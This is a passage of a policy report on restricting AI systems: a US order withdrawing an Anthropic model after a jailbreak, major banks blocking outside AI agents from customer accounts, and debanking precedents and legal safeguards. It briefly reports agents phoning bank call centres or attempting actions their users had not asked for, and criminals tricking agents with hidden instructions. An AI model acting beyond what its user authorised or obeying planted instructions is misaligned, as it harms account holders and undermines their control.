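The order may also influence companies that never received one. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary process in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. When a member of Congress asked what would make the next company take part, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default.

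### Who checked the decision?

Kessler told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July that no interagency review had preceded the order and that the law did not require one. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but an is-informed letter does not need their approval. An application to sell one machine to one foreign buyer can therefore get more scrutiny than an order that withdraws a model worldwide.

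Speed is the best practical argument for acting before a review, since news of a jailbreak can spread within hours, but it doesn't justify skipping the review altogether. Kessler argued that his bureau did not need one at all. He declined to confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out, but said, "It wasn't based on a phone call."

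Democrats on the committee objected to what they saw as ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

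Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law. It also warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new models, because nobody knows how to prevent every narrow jailbreak. Just Security could not tell why the department had singled out Anthropic. Some observers suspected that the government was targeting the company, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in February.

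### What the June cutoff cost users

Anthropic apologised for the disruption but published no estimate of what users lost. Most of them probably lost fairly little, because the cutoff was short and Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed available. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it.

Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, so even small losses could add up. If there were 200 million users and one in a hundred lost an hour of work switching to something else, the total would be 2 million hours. Restoring access on 1 July would not have recovered that time.

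The organisations using Mythos 5 for defence may have had more trouble finding a replacement, since Anthropic considers it better at this work than any other model. Any flaw they would have found with it in those two weeks may have stayed unfixed longer, and an attacker might have found it first.

If the same order had come a year later, after hospitals or power companies had built Fable 5 into their daily work, 18 days without it could have been very damaging. The limited harm in June depended a good deal on timing, so it is weak evidence of how easily users would recover from a similar order.

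### Why banks shut AI agents out of accounts

Meta launched its Muse assistant in September 2026, and some people gave Muse or similar agents their bank passwords. A password gives an agent much more power than a card number, since it can let the agent see everything in the account and transfer savings as well as buy things.

On 13 October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that the bank would not let just any outside agent into customer accounts. "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them," he said (ABC Money, *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts*, 2026). Similar announcements and reports about other firms followed within ten days. The table draws on National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*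 (2026) and Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*.

| Firm | What it restricted | What it still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents cannot log in with a customer's password, move money or pay bills | Reading data such as balances, through approved providers |
| Citi | Outside agents cannot log in or make transactions on its digital platforms | Limited reading of data, through certain approved providers |
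| Bank of America | It limits agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for their payments | Reading balances, through approved connections |
| Morgan Stanley | It blocks outside agents from its platforms | No exception reported |
| Charles Schwab | It blocks unauthorised agents, including Muse | It is building connections for reading balances and doing research |
| Wells Fargo | No outright block, but it can limit or end an agent's access at any time | Use of agents at the customer's own risk |

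For read-only access, which banks call open banking, the customer authorises a data company such as Plaid, and the bank sends information to that company through a separate connection. The agent can then warn its user that the rent is due but cannot pay it. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that Schwab will use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to other software. Schwab will set the permissions that stop agents from moving money, because the standard does not make a connection read-only by itself.

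Most of these rules apply to every outside agent, however well it has behaved, but customers can still log in and make payments themselves. An agent may also still be able to shop with a card, although JPMorgan tries to block that too. These banks have begun to build the two-tier system that Denton proposed, without any new law.

### The reasons the banks gave

The security argument against customers sharing passwords with AI agents is strong. As National Law Review explains, a bank's computers cannot tell the customer from an agent that logs in with the customer's password. The agent has all the customer's permissions and no limits of its own, and the bank has no separate record of what the agent did. Criminals can also trick an agent with hidden instructions, or set up a fake agent to collect passwords.

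There is much less evidence that agents have done damage. Axios reported in October that some agents had phoned bank call centres or tried to do things their users had not asked for, and IBTimes UK notes that in many cases customers had given the agents their passwords. Gulf News found no confirmed reports of customers losing money. Morgan Stanley blocked agents although it had not seen a rogue one on its platforms. A bank does not have to wait for a theft before closing a security gap, but these reports do not show how large the danger is.

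It is also unclear how well the blocks work. Schwab's chief executive said the company stopped attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, but that figure includes only the agents Schwab recognised. A banking source told Reuters that banks usually spot agents that use customers' passwords, although other bank executives had been much less confident about detecting agents.

Liability is the banks' other stated concern. If an agent sends money to the wrong person, the bank, the customer and the agent's developer may each expect one of the others to pay. Bank of America says a human should approve money leaving an account until the rules are clear. It is also working with agent developers so that customers can trace money an agent has moved.

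Wells Fargo's terms, which took effect on 24 November, treat every transaction that an AI agent starts as authorised by the customer. JPMorgan will do much the same from January 2027, even though it forbids agents to log in. If an agent gets past JPMorgan's block and makes a mistake, the bank can argue that the customer should bear the loss. Meta, by contrast, offers Muse users free cover of up to $1,000 per claim, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*.

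### Cheap deposits

Banks have another reason to keep agents out. American current (checking) accounts pay about 0.1 per cent interest on average. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned that AI agents could automatically move people's spare cash into accounts paying between 3.3 and 5 per cent.

The Paypers reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits on which they pay no interest. Paying 3 per cent would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings. A customer with $10,000 in an average account would earn another $320 a year by moving the money to one that pays 3.3 per cent. An agent would make that move for the many people who could already do it themselves but never get round to it.

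A bank can have both good security reasons and a financial interest, so the $47 billion does not prove that the stated reasons are false. Security alone fully explains a ban on shared passwords, but it explains less well why banks have no safer channel through which an agent could propose a transfer for the customer to approve. Banks could lack one because liability is unsettled, or because they want to keep the deposits.

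The pattern of blocks is inconclusive. Wells Fargo is one of the three banks with the most to lose in Slok's calculation, yet it let agents in at the customer's risk. But several firms that keep outside agents from moving money are developing their own tools. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*, JPMorgan is building a service called Smart Cash to move customers' spare money, and Schwab is introducing an assistant called Charley. Customers who get used to a bank's own tool may never switch to an independent one, even if the bank later lifts its block.

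JPMorgan's 2025 dispute with the data company Plaid over access to customers' data hints at what may happen next. PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* notes that the dispute ended with a paid access agreement. JPMorgan might give outside agents access on similar terms, in which case the block would have served partly as a bargaining position.

The public also has an interest in stable deposits, because banks use them to fund loans. Slok argued that widespread use of such agents could affect the wider financial system. If that is the concern, regulators are better placed than banks to decide how much interest savers should give up to keep deposits stable.

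### What regulators have done

Bank executives raised the growth of agents with the Federal Reserve, which declined to comment publicly. Regulators privately welcomed the restrictions, according to The Paypers, and officials thought the law might need to be clearer about how a customer authorises an agent and who pays for its mistakes.

The closest thing to a rule on customers' agents is the open banking rule that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued in 2024. It would have required banks to share a customer's account data for free with third parties the customer had authorised. A federal court blocked its enforcement, and the bureau is now reconsidering it. The bureau has yet to settle, among other things, whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's representative. If an AI agent counts, banks may have to let it read account data.

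The framework for examiners in the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) covers the AI that banks use in their own business. (The American government now calls AI "super intelligence".) The law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that the framework creates no new requirements and that examiners will consider, among other things, whether an AI system's actions can be reversed. Examiners could apply the framework to a bank's own tool for moving money, but it doesn't tell a bank when to admit a customer's agent.

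Singapore has gone further towards letting agents into its banking system. On 19 November, Chia Der Jiun, who heads the Monetary Authority of Singapore, announced a "Know Your Agent" protocol. Under it, a bank would be able to check an agent's identity, whom it represents, what it is authorised to do, where it comes from and how reliable it is. Banks could then decide what each agent may do and give agents their own secure channel, according to the Straits Times article *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*. The plan closely resembles the agent channels and agent IDs that Chan and colleagues proposed.

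Suppose a small company's agent asks to pay a supplier's £900 bill. If the agent shares the company's password, the bank sees only the company's login. Under the protocol, the bank would know that the request came from an agent and that the company had allowed it to pay existing suppliers up to £1,000. The bank could make that payment but refuse a £900 transfer to a stranger. If the agent went wrong, the bank could block it without affecting the company's staff.

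Chia still advised people not to give agents their passwords, because there was too little assurance that agents were safe. The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* describes a planned testing scheme in which banks would let agents manage companies' cash and make payments, with each bank setting its own controls. The scheme builds on a paper that the authority and financial firms published in July. Like Denton's register, it would help only with agents that identify themselves, since a criminal's agent could still log in with a stolen password.

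### Changes since October

In November, more banks shifted the risk of using agents onto their customers. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citi, Citizens and PNC changed their terms to make customers responsible for what their agents do, even if somebody hacks the agent. Hill (2026) reports in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* that lawyers expect disputes over such cases to end up in court.

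Some AI companies have accepted the banks' distinction between reading financial data and making payments. Google and Anthropic introduced tools that let their AI systems examine a user's finances but not spend money. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy that would let an agent signal that it is acting for a customer.

The technology investor David Sacks called read-only access a sensible interim step but argued that banks should move towards supporting agents that customers direct. The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) quotes his example of American Express, which has an authorised connection in Muse that lets users grant, limit and revoke access. JPMorgan has given no date for letting outside agents act in its accounts.

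### A public order and private rules compared

The June order was much more drastic than the banks' rules, but it lasted less than three weeks. It disrupted so many people that both Anthropic and the government had good reason to settle quickly. The banks' rules inconvenience relatively few people, who can still do their banking by hand, so there is less pressure to change them. A mild restriction can do as much harm as a severe one if it lasts long enough. For example, a rule that does a twentieth as much harm per day as another does as much harm in 360 days as the harsher rule does in 18.

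Customers can avoid a private rule more easily. A customer who wants an agent to manage their account can move to Wells Fargo and accept the risk, whereas nobody could get Fable 5 from another company in June. Switching banks helps less as more banks adopt similar rules, and several did so within days of one another without any public order.

A public official also has to answer for a decision in a way that a bank does not. Kessler's answers to Congress were incomplete, but members of both parties could question him in public. Dimon answered an analyst from another bank on a quarterly earnings call in which JPMorgan's customers had no part.

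The two restrictions also differ in what it takes to end them. The government objected to a particular fault, so Anthropic could train a classifier to fix it and ask the government to lift the restriction. The banks object to outside agents in general, so a developer can't end their restriction just by making its own agent safer. JPMorgan would turn away even a flawless Muse, at least until the bank has a way to recognise it and a reason to let it move deposits.

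## How much damage do frozen accounts and payment bans do to people?

When a bank or card network blocks a harmless AI agent, the mistake harms the person or firm whose money the agent spends. Banks have been freezing and closing people's accounts for much longer than they have been blocking agents. Those cases show what people lose and how much of it they get back once they can use an account again.

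Freezing an account usually does more harm than blocking an agent. A shop whose purchasing agent loses its card can still pay suppliers by hand, but a shop with a frozen account can't pay them at all. If the bank can't tell the agent from its owner, it has to block both. In *UK Payment Accounts* (2023), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) explains that losing an account can stop people from receiving wages, disrupt a firm's trade and prevent a charity from giving aid.

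### Nine days in Canada

In early 2022, truckers and other opponents of Canada's Covid rules blocked the streets around Parliament in Ottawa for about three weeks. The government declared an emergency on 14 February. The next day it ordered banks to stop dealing with anyone taking part in the blockades. Banks did not need a court's permission, and customers could not sue them for complying.

The police gave banks some names, and the banks had to look for others themselves. The banks froze about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million. Most of the streets were clear by 21 February, and the banks began to release the accounts. The government ended the emergency on 23 February, about nine days after it began.

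This is about as quick as a mass restoration of access gets, but even a freeze this short affected people who had done nothing. It covered joint accounts, so some protesters' spouses lost access to their money too. Justice Paul Rouleau, who led the public inquiry, accepted that the freezes had helped persuade protesters to leave. He criticised the government for not giving people a clear way to recover their accounts once they had gone home. (A federal court ruled in 2024 that the government had acted unlawfully in declaring the emergency.)

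The freezes were short largely because the emergency was short. The government wanted the streets cleared, and everyone could see when they were. A bank that suspects a customer of fraud, or an AI agent of being dangerous, has no such clear point at which to lift a freeze.

### Why banks drop harmless customers

Operation Choke Point was an American campaign against fraud that lasted about four years. In 2013 the Department of Justice began investigating banks that handled payments for dishonest merchants, and it subpoenaed more than 50 banks and payment processors. The campaign involved no general order to close accounts. The first settlement came in January 2014, when Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina paid $1.2 million. The bank had earned about $850,000 in fees from a processor that worked for payday lenders.

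Other banks could see that such customers might cost more than they brought in. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, had also published a list of merchants it considered high-risk. The list included legal businesses such as gun shops and coin dealers alongside Ponzi schemes. Payday lenders and other lawful businesses complained that banks they had used for years were dropping them.

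Officials disputed how far the government was to blame. The Justice Department's internal investigators concluded in 2015 that its lawyers had not improperly targeted lawful businesses. The FDIC withdrew its list in 2014, and the department ended Operation Choke Point in 2017. Payday lenders sued the FDIC and settled in 2019 without compensation, though the FDIC acknowledged that some employees had departed from its policies. Nobody has a reliable count of the accounts that banks closed.

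A bank can have a good financial reason for overcompliance, which is restriction beyond what the law requires. The FCA fined the British bank Monzo £21 million for weak controls against financial crime, according to Eastern Eye's *Monzo wrongly rejected over 1,000 fraud complaints last year, data suggests*. Monzo had let customers register implausible addresses, including Buckingham Palace. By contrast, a bank pays a £650 fee when a customer takes a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes with financial firms. The first three complaints each year are free, according to City AM's *Banks ombudsman complaints slump after Treasury overhaul*. Monzo's fine would have paid the fees for about 32,000 complaints.

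Suppose a customer earns a bank £50 a year. The bank thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the customer is a criminal who will cost it £100,000 in fines and refunds, so keeping the account has an expected cost of £100. Closing it costs the bank the £50 profit, plus £6.50 on average if one customer in a hundred complains to the Ombudsman. The bank is therefore £43.50 better off closing the account, even though 999 out of 1,000 such customers are innocent.

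If each innocent customer loses £500 in late fees, missed work and time spent finding another bank, closing 1,000 accounts costs them almost £500,000. The closures prevent only £100,000 of harm, even if the one criminal would have done as much damage to the public as the bank feared. But the bank does not pay for the customers' losses. If it had to fully compensate one in ten innocent customers, it would do better to keep the accounts open.

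The same calculation applies to AI agents, probably more strongly, because a customer whose agent is blocked may well keep the account and pay by hand. The bank would then lose even less by blocking the agent than by closing the account.

### Games that no law banned

Overcompliance can also build up along a chain of firms. In July 2025 the Australian campaign group Collective Shout urged payment companies to stop serving online shops that sold games depicting rape and incest. A few days later, Valve, which runs the large games shop Steam, banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed many adult games.

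A smaller shop, itch.io, then hid all of its more than 20,000 adult works from search. It said it had to act too urgently to warn the creators. Creators whose work had nothing to do with the complaint also lost visibility.

Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions. Valve replied that Mastercard had not contacted it directly, but that processors and banks had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage its brand. Both statements can be true, because Mastercard had a vague rule, the banks and processors applied it cautiously, and the shops went further to be safe. A creator who wanted to appeal could not easily find out which firm had made the decision.

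Valve said that PayPal's bank had stopped handling Steam payments in certain currencies for all games, which affected ordinary customers too. At the end of July, itch.io began returning free adult works to its search results while it looked for payment firms that would accept the paid ones. Games that came back had still missed days of sales, which matter most for new releases.

Something similar could happen to AI agents if a card network adopted a general rule against unsafe ones. A bank might read the rule as covering any agent made by a small company, and a shop might then block all agents to avoid trouble with its bank, even though the network had asked for neither.

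### Sanctions on a prosecutor and a bank

In February 2025, the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court prosecutor, over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Khan lost his Microsoft email account, and the Associated Press reported in May 2025 that British banks had also blocked his accounts.

Chavez writes that Microsoft told the UK Parliament that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to disconnect Khan. Microsoft later corrected that testimony as inaccurate, after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose its service entirely. If those reports are right, the court made the final decision but had little choice. Everyone who worked at the court could have lost their email, even though the sanctions named Khan and not the court.

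Firms outside the United States can also overcomply with American sanctions. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, was sanctioned by the United States in August 2025. He told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts, that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France, and that some non-American banks were closing the accounts of people under sanctions. European law may not require a European bank to close these accounts, but access to dollars is worth far more to the bank than one customer's account.

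The Swiss bank MBaer closed after the US Treasury merely proposed, on 26 February 2026, cutting it off from the US financial system. According to Debevoise's *FinCEN Proposes Cutting Off Swiss Bank MBaer’s U.S. Financial System Access* (2026), the Treasury accused MBaer of serving money launderers and sanctions evaders, particularly from Venezuela, Russia and Iran. *Measures at MBaer Merchant Bank AG* (2026), by the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, confirms that the proposal was still open for public consultation.

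FINMA had withdrawn MBaer's licence about three weeks before the American announcement, and the bank was still operating only because a court had suspended the withdrawal during its appeal. MBaer dropped the appeal the day after the announcement. Chavez and the law firm Willkie (2026) both present this as a response to the American threat, while FINMA (2026) gives the order of events without saying that one caused the other.

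FINMA's findings also make MBaer a poor example of an innocent victim. The regulator found that 98 per cent of the assets the bank had most recently received came from high-risk clients, and that the bank had helped clients get around official asset freezes. MBaer might have closed anyway, but nobody will now learn whether its appeal would have succeeded, and the American consultation could no longer help it. The bank had more than 60 employees and almost 700 client relationships, and some of the employees and clients had probably done nothing wrong.

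A company that makes AI agents could be just as vulnerable to a proposed ban. If a regulator announced that it was considering banning the company's agents, banks and shops might drop them that day. Even if the regulator later decided against the ban, the company might already have run out of money.

### How many closures are mistakes?

The best British figures are in the FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026), which counts the customer relationships that banks ended mainly because of financial crime concerns, and Cavaglieri's *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account*, which gives figures for complaints to the Ombudsman about account closures.

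| Financial year | Relationships that banks ended over financial crime | Complaints to the Ombudsman about closures | Share of complaints upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 45,091 | Not given | Not given |
| 2022–23 | 317,290 | 2,683 | 27% |
| 2023–24 | 408,218 | 3,858 | 36% |
| 2024–25 | 453,230 | About 4,000 | Unpublished |

Closures over financial crime rose tenfold in eight years, but mistaken closures may not have risen as much. Britain tightened its money-laundering rules in 2017, and banks may also have caught more criminals. The FCA counts customer relationships rather than accounts, although newspapers often report its figures as accounts.

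The 36 per cent is also hard to interpret. Customers who complain are probably more likely than others to have been wronged, and the Ombudsman may uphold a complaint about short notice even if the bank had good reason to close the account. Applying that share to all 453,230 closures would give about 163,000 mistakes, while applying it only to the roughly 4,000 complaints would give about 1,400. The true number is probably somewhere in between.

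The Financial Ombudsman Service received less than one complaint for every 100 relationships that banks ended. Some of the customers who did not complain were no doubt criminals. Others may not have known they could complain, or may have been too busy finding another bank. Some closures are simple mistakes. One woman went to the Ombudsman after her bank closed her account instead of her twin sister's.

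Banks' own records do not establish how much damage frozen and closed accounts do to people. In 2023 the FCA asked 34 firms about the accounts they had refused, suspended or closed. Across the middle half of firms, closures over a year ranged from 0.2 to 3.4 per cent of personal accounts and from 1 to 6.9 per cent of business accounts. Many of these accounts were dormant. But several firms recorded the reason for more than half of their personal account suspensions as "other", and some sent figures that implied they had closed or suspended more accounts than they held.

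American regulators have treated debanking, the closing or refusing of accounts, mostly as a question of political bias. On 14 October 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) published a review of the nine largest national banks. The OCC examined nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of documents, but could not work out how many customers the banks had turned away or what it had cost them, according to National Law Review's *OCC Final Report on Debanking Focuses on Subjective Risk Practices*.

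The preliminary findings in OCC (2025) described restrictions on lawful industries, including coal, tobacco and private prisons. One bank restricted businesses for activities that were "not illegal" but contrary to its values. The final review added individual cases. *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) reports that Capital One turned away a gun rights group and organisations that supported abortion rights. JPMorgan repeatedly refused commercial services to a conservative retailer, and employees later removed references to its politics from internal records. CBS News' *Top U.S. banks dropped customers over political and religious views, regulator says* reports that WePay, a payment processor JPMorgan owned, closed the accounts of several merchants selling Trump-related goods. JPMorgan said that it had corrected the problem and that WePay no longer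 operates.

President Trump ordered the review, and he is suing JPMorgan over the closure of his own accounts, so the OCC was not working in a neutral setting. Its report is not a ruling that any bank broke the law. But it describes banks refusing customers on both sides of politics, and JPMorgan agreed that years of regulatory scrutiny had made banks too cautious. The OCC also thought that industry restrictions might have hurt small businesses most while banks made exceptions for lucrative customers, which is how a bank weighing profit against risk would behave.

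In Britain, by contrast, the FCA found no case in 2023 in which a customer's political opinions were the main reason for an account closure. A&O Shearman's *UK Financial Conduct Authority Reports on Payment Account Access and Closures* reports that a follow-up found no evidence of such closures either, though the data were limited. British banks may behave differently, or their records may be less revealing. In the first FCA study, the banks supplied the reasons themselves, whereas the OCC read internal documents.

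### What banks can and cannot tell a customer

Banks have a duty to stop crime, and serving a criminal can harm other people. Fraudsters tricked people in Britain into sending them about £450 million in 2024, Eastern Eye reports. Since that year banks have had to refund most victims, and the bank that received the money normally pays half. This gives banks a strong reason to shut a suspicious account before another victim pays into it.

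The trade body UK Finance says that banks close only a small proportion of accounts, after "extensive review and investigation". *Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down* (O'Donnell, 2026) also quotes James Graham of the Prosperity Institute, a think tank, who says that nobody believes all 453,000 customers were financial criminals. Both statements can be true, because banks may lawfully drop a customer without proof of a crime.

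Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. When an American bank suspects a crime, it files a suspicious activity report with the government, and the law forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report. This avoids alerting money launderers, who could move the money or destroy evidence, but it also denies an innocent customer who sold a car for cash the chance to show the bank the receipt.

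The OCC accepted that secrecy explained some, but not all, of the banks' unhelpful letters. In September 2026 it and other agencies clarified that banks can generally discuss the underlying transactions with a customer if they do not reveal the report. So a bank could ask where £9,000 came from without saying why it wanted to know. The OCC also warned that a bank could use financial crime as a pretext for dropping an unwanted customer, though it did not find that any bank had done so.

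A bank investigating an AI agent would face a similar problem. Telling the owner exactly which purchases looked suspicious would let an honest owner explain them or repair the agent, but it would also show a dishonest owner how to avoid detection next time.

### Which losses last

Late wages are among the easier losses to put right, at least for someone with savings. Once the bank releases the money, the remaining loss may be a late fee or a few days' interest. The Ombudsman can order a bank to reopen an account and pay compensation for financial losses and distress, but a worker without savings may have gone without medicine by then.

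Banks reopen accounts less often than the Ombudsman's powers suggest. Cavaglieri warns customers that a bank is unlikely to reverse its decision even if the closure was unfair. Many people therefore recover by finding another bank. The nine largest British banks and building societies must offer a basic account to eligible people who cannot get another one, but businesses and charities have no equivalent protection.

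The damage to a business can jump as a restriction continues. Suppose a café has £8,000 in a second account and spends £1,000 a day on wages, rent and food. If a bank freezes its main account for a week, the café survives on its savings and recovers the frozen money afterwards. If the freeze lasts two weeks, the café may have to close, and its staff will look for other jobs. Unfreezing the account would then no longer bring the café back. Most businesses that lose only an AI agent could survive longer than this, though a shop run almost entirely by agents might not.

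Damage to a reputation can also outlast the restriction. British banks share warnings about suspected fraud through a database run by Cifas, a fraud prevention organisation. A warning can stay there for up to six years and lead other banks to refuse the customer. Cavaglieri explains that it does not appear on an ordinary credit report, so people may discover it only after several refusals. They can challenge a mistaken warning with the firm that recorded it, then with Cifas and finally with the Ombudsman, but other banks may keep refusing them until it is removed.

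Singapore's plan for identifying agents could create the same difficulty, because banks would check how reliable an agent is before letting it act. If one bank wrongly suspended an agent and the suspension stayed on the agent's record, other banks might refuse the agent long after the first bank had let it back in. Deleting the suspension from the record would be easy, but somebody would also have to know which banks had already acted on it.

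Deterred speech is even harder to remedy, because the people affected may never have lost an account. The Canadian order covered people who sent money to the blockades after it took effect. The police said they had not given banks a list of donors, but donors could not have known that in advance, and some may have stopped giving to lawful protests as well. A game designer who saw itch.io hide 20,000 works might decide to write about something safer. People deterred in these ways have no closed account to reopen or loss to claim for, and they don't appear in the figures for closures and complaints.

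## What safeguards would limit over-broad or abusive restriction?

Lifting a freeze does not reopen a café that has already closed, or recover donations that people were too frightened to make. Compensation will never cover every loss, so safeguards have to prevent bad restrictions and shorten the ones they fail to prevent.

Restrictions go wrong in two main ways. An authority may act in good faith but restrict too many people, or it may use its power for a purpose the law does not allow, such as punishing a critic. Most safeguards help against both, because an official who has to name a target, give reasons and face an independent reviewer will find it harder to be careless or vindictive.

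| What can go wrong | Safeguard | What it could mean for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Officials act on a vague sense of danger | A law that lists the grounds for restriction | Evidence of hijacking is a ground, but "unsafe AI" is not |
| Firms have to guess whom to restrict | The narrowest target that would work, named in the order | The order identifies one agent's payment token |
| The decision rests on a mistake | Notice, reasons and a chance to reply | The owner can explain an odd purchase |
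| Nobody gets round to lifting the restriction | A time limit with automatic expiry | Payments resume on a fixed date unless somebody renews the ban |
| Officials judge their own decisions | Independent review | A separate panel hears the owner's challenge |
| The owner wins but still cannot trade | A route to restoration | The bank tells every firm it warned that the agent is cleared |
| The firm that makes the mistake pays nothing for it | Compensation | The owner recovers late fees and lost sales |
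| The restriction stops wages or medicine | Protection for essential payments | A hospital's agent can still pay its usual suppliers |
| Nobody knows how often the power misfires | Published counts of use and error | The authority reports holds, reversals and delays |

### What courts have required of governments

In October 2001, a UN Security Council committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Osama bin Laden. The European Union then froze his assets without showing him any evidence or giving him a hearing. Statewatch (2008) reported that the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled the freeze on 3 September 2008, along with a freeze on Al Barakaat, part of a network that Somalis abroad used to send money home. The court concluded that the rights to be heard and to effective judicial review "were patently not respected".

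The court allowed the first freeze without warning, since a warning would give people time to move their money. But it required the authorities to give their reasons soon afterwards, so that the person could answer them and a judge could check them.

The court ruled for Kadi but kept his assets frozen for another three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The EU sent him a short summary of its reasons and then froze his assets again. According to vLex, it announced in December 2009 that it had complied with the ruling.

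That same month, the Security Council created the post of Ombudsperson, an independent official who reviews requests from people to be removed from its al-Qaeda list. The Ombudsperson gathers information, puts the allegations to the person and reports to the committee. At first, a single committee member could still block a removal. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep the name or a member takes the case to the Security Council. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012, 11 years after listing him.

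Britain's leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), from which British judges take their four questions about proportionality. The case concerned a direction that the Treasury issued on 9 October 2009, requiring every financial firm in Britain to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank, because of the bank's alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme.

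The law behind the direction already contained three safeguards: the direction would lapse after 28 days unless Parliament approved it, it had to be proportionate, and the bank could challenge it in court. The Supreme Court still set the direction aside.

The judges found, by five votes to four, that the Treasury had no good reason to single out Bank Mellat. Any bank might unknowingly handle payments for a weapons programme, and comparable Iranian banks posed the same risk. Administrative Law Matters' *First Principles* explains that the Treasury also changed its account during the litigation, from describing the bank as an active participant to describing it as an unwitting one. Parliament had therefore approved the direction for reasons that the Treasury did not defend in court.

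The judges also found, by six votes to three, that the Treasury should have given the bank a chance to respond before issuing the direction. A warning would have done no harm, because the bank could rearrange its affairs as easily after the direction as before it. The right to go to court later was not enough, since the direction took effect at once. The dissenting judges thought that Parliament had already decided what procedure to follow, and that deciding case by case whom to warn would put the Treasury in an unduly difficult position.

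The court also examined secret evidence without the bank present. According to McNair International's *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury*, the judges found nothing in the secret judgment that could have affected their reasoning on the main appeal. A claim that evidence must stay secret is therefore not a reliable sign that the evidence matters.

A rule against arbitrary targeting needs to be paired with a rule against excessive breadth, because a regulator could satisfy the first by restricting everyone. Suppose a regulator bans one company's shopping agents because outsiders can trick them with hidden text, although every company's agents share that weakness. The company could object that the ban is arbitrary, and the regulator could respond by extending it to every company's agents. That would be fairer to the company but much worse for the public.

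Canadian judges have examined both the 2022 emergency declaration and the order that froze protesters' bank accounts. The government argued that its measures were targeted, proportional and limited in time, according to CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026). In January 2026, the Federal Court of Appeal upheld the earlier ruling that the declaration was unlawful, in *2026 FCA 6* (2026). The court accepted that the account order had a pressing aim, but found that banks had carried it out in an "ad hoc" way, "fraught with confusion".

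The order required banks to report, without a warrant, the property of anyone they had "reason to believe" it covered. Jain (2026) explains in *Canadian Courts Are Holding the Line on National Emergency Powers* that the government gave banks no formal lists or clear guidance, so they used news reports and the internet to work out whose accounts to freeze. People whose accounts they froze by mistake had no process for challenging the decision. The court named safeguards the government could have used instead, including a stricter standard of suspicion, a formal review and prior approval by a neutral official.

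The public inquiry had concluded that the government did meet the legal threshold for an emergency. On 22 October 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal, along with cross-appeals from two civil liberties groups, according to Juno News' *Supreme Court to hear Ottawa's Emergencies Act appeal*. The rulings against the government stand while the appeal is pending.

Although their outcomes differ, the three cases all allow an authority to act without warning when a warning would defeat the purpose, as long as it then quickly explains itself to somebody who can overrule it. An AI agent can empty an account in seconds, so an authority can usually place a first hold on its payments without warning. An authority that plans to ban a company's agents next month has to warn the company first.

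### Rules for closing accounts and cutting off services

Legislators have also begun to limit what banks may do on their own initiative. Since 28 April 2026, British banks have had to give 90 days' notice before closing an account, up from two months. They must explain the reason in enough detail for the customer to understand it, and say how to complain. The new rules cover only contracts made on or after that date. Banks can also skip the notice when they suspect serious crime, even though innocent customers most need an explanation in those cases.

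Blocking an agent without closing its owner's account would not trigger these rules. A British regulation from 2017 may be more useful. It lets a bank stop a card or similar payment instrument for security reasons, but the bank must normally tell the customer why and must restore the instrument once those reasons no longer apply. If courts treat an agent's token as a payment instrument, owners already have a basic right to notice and restoration.

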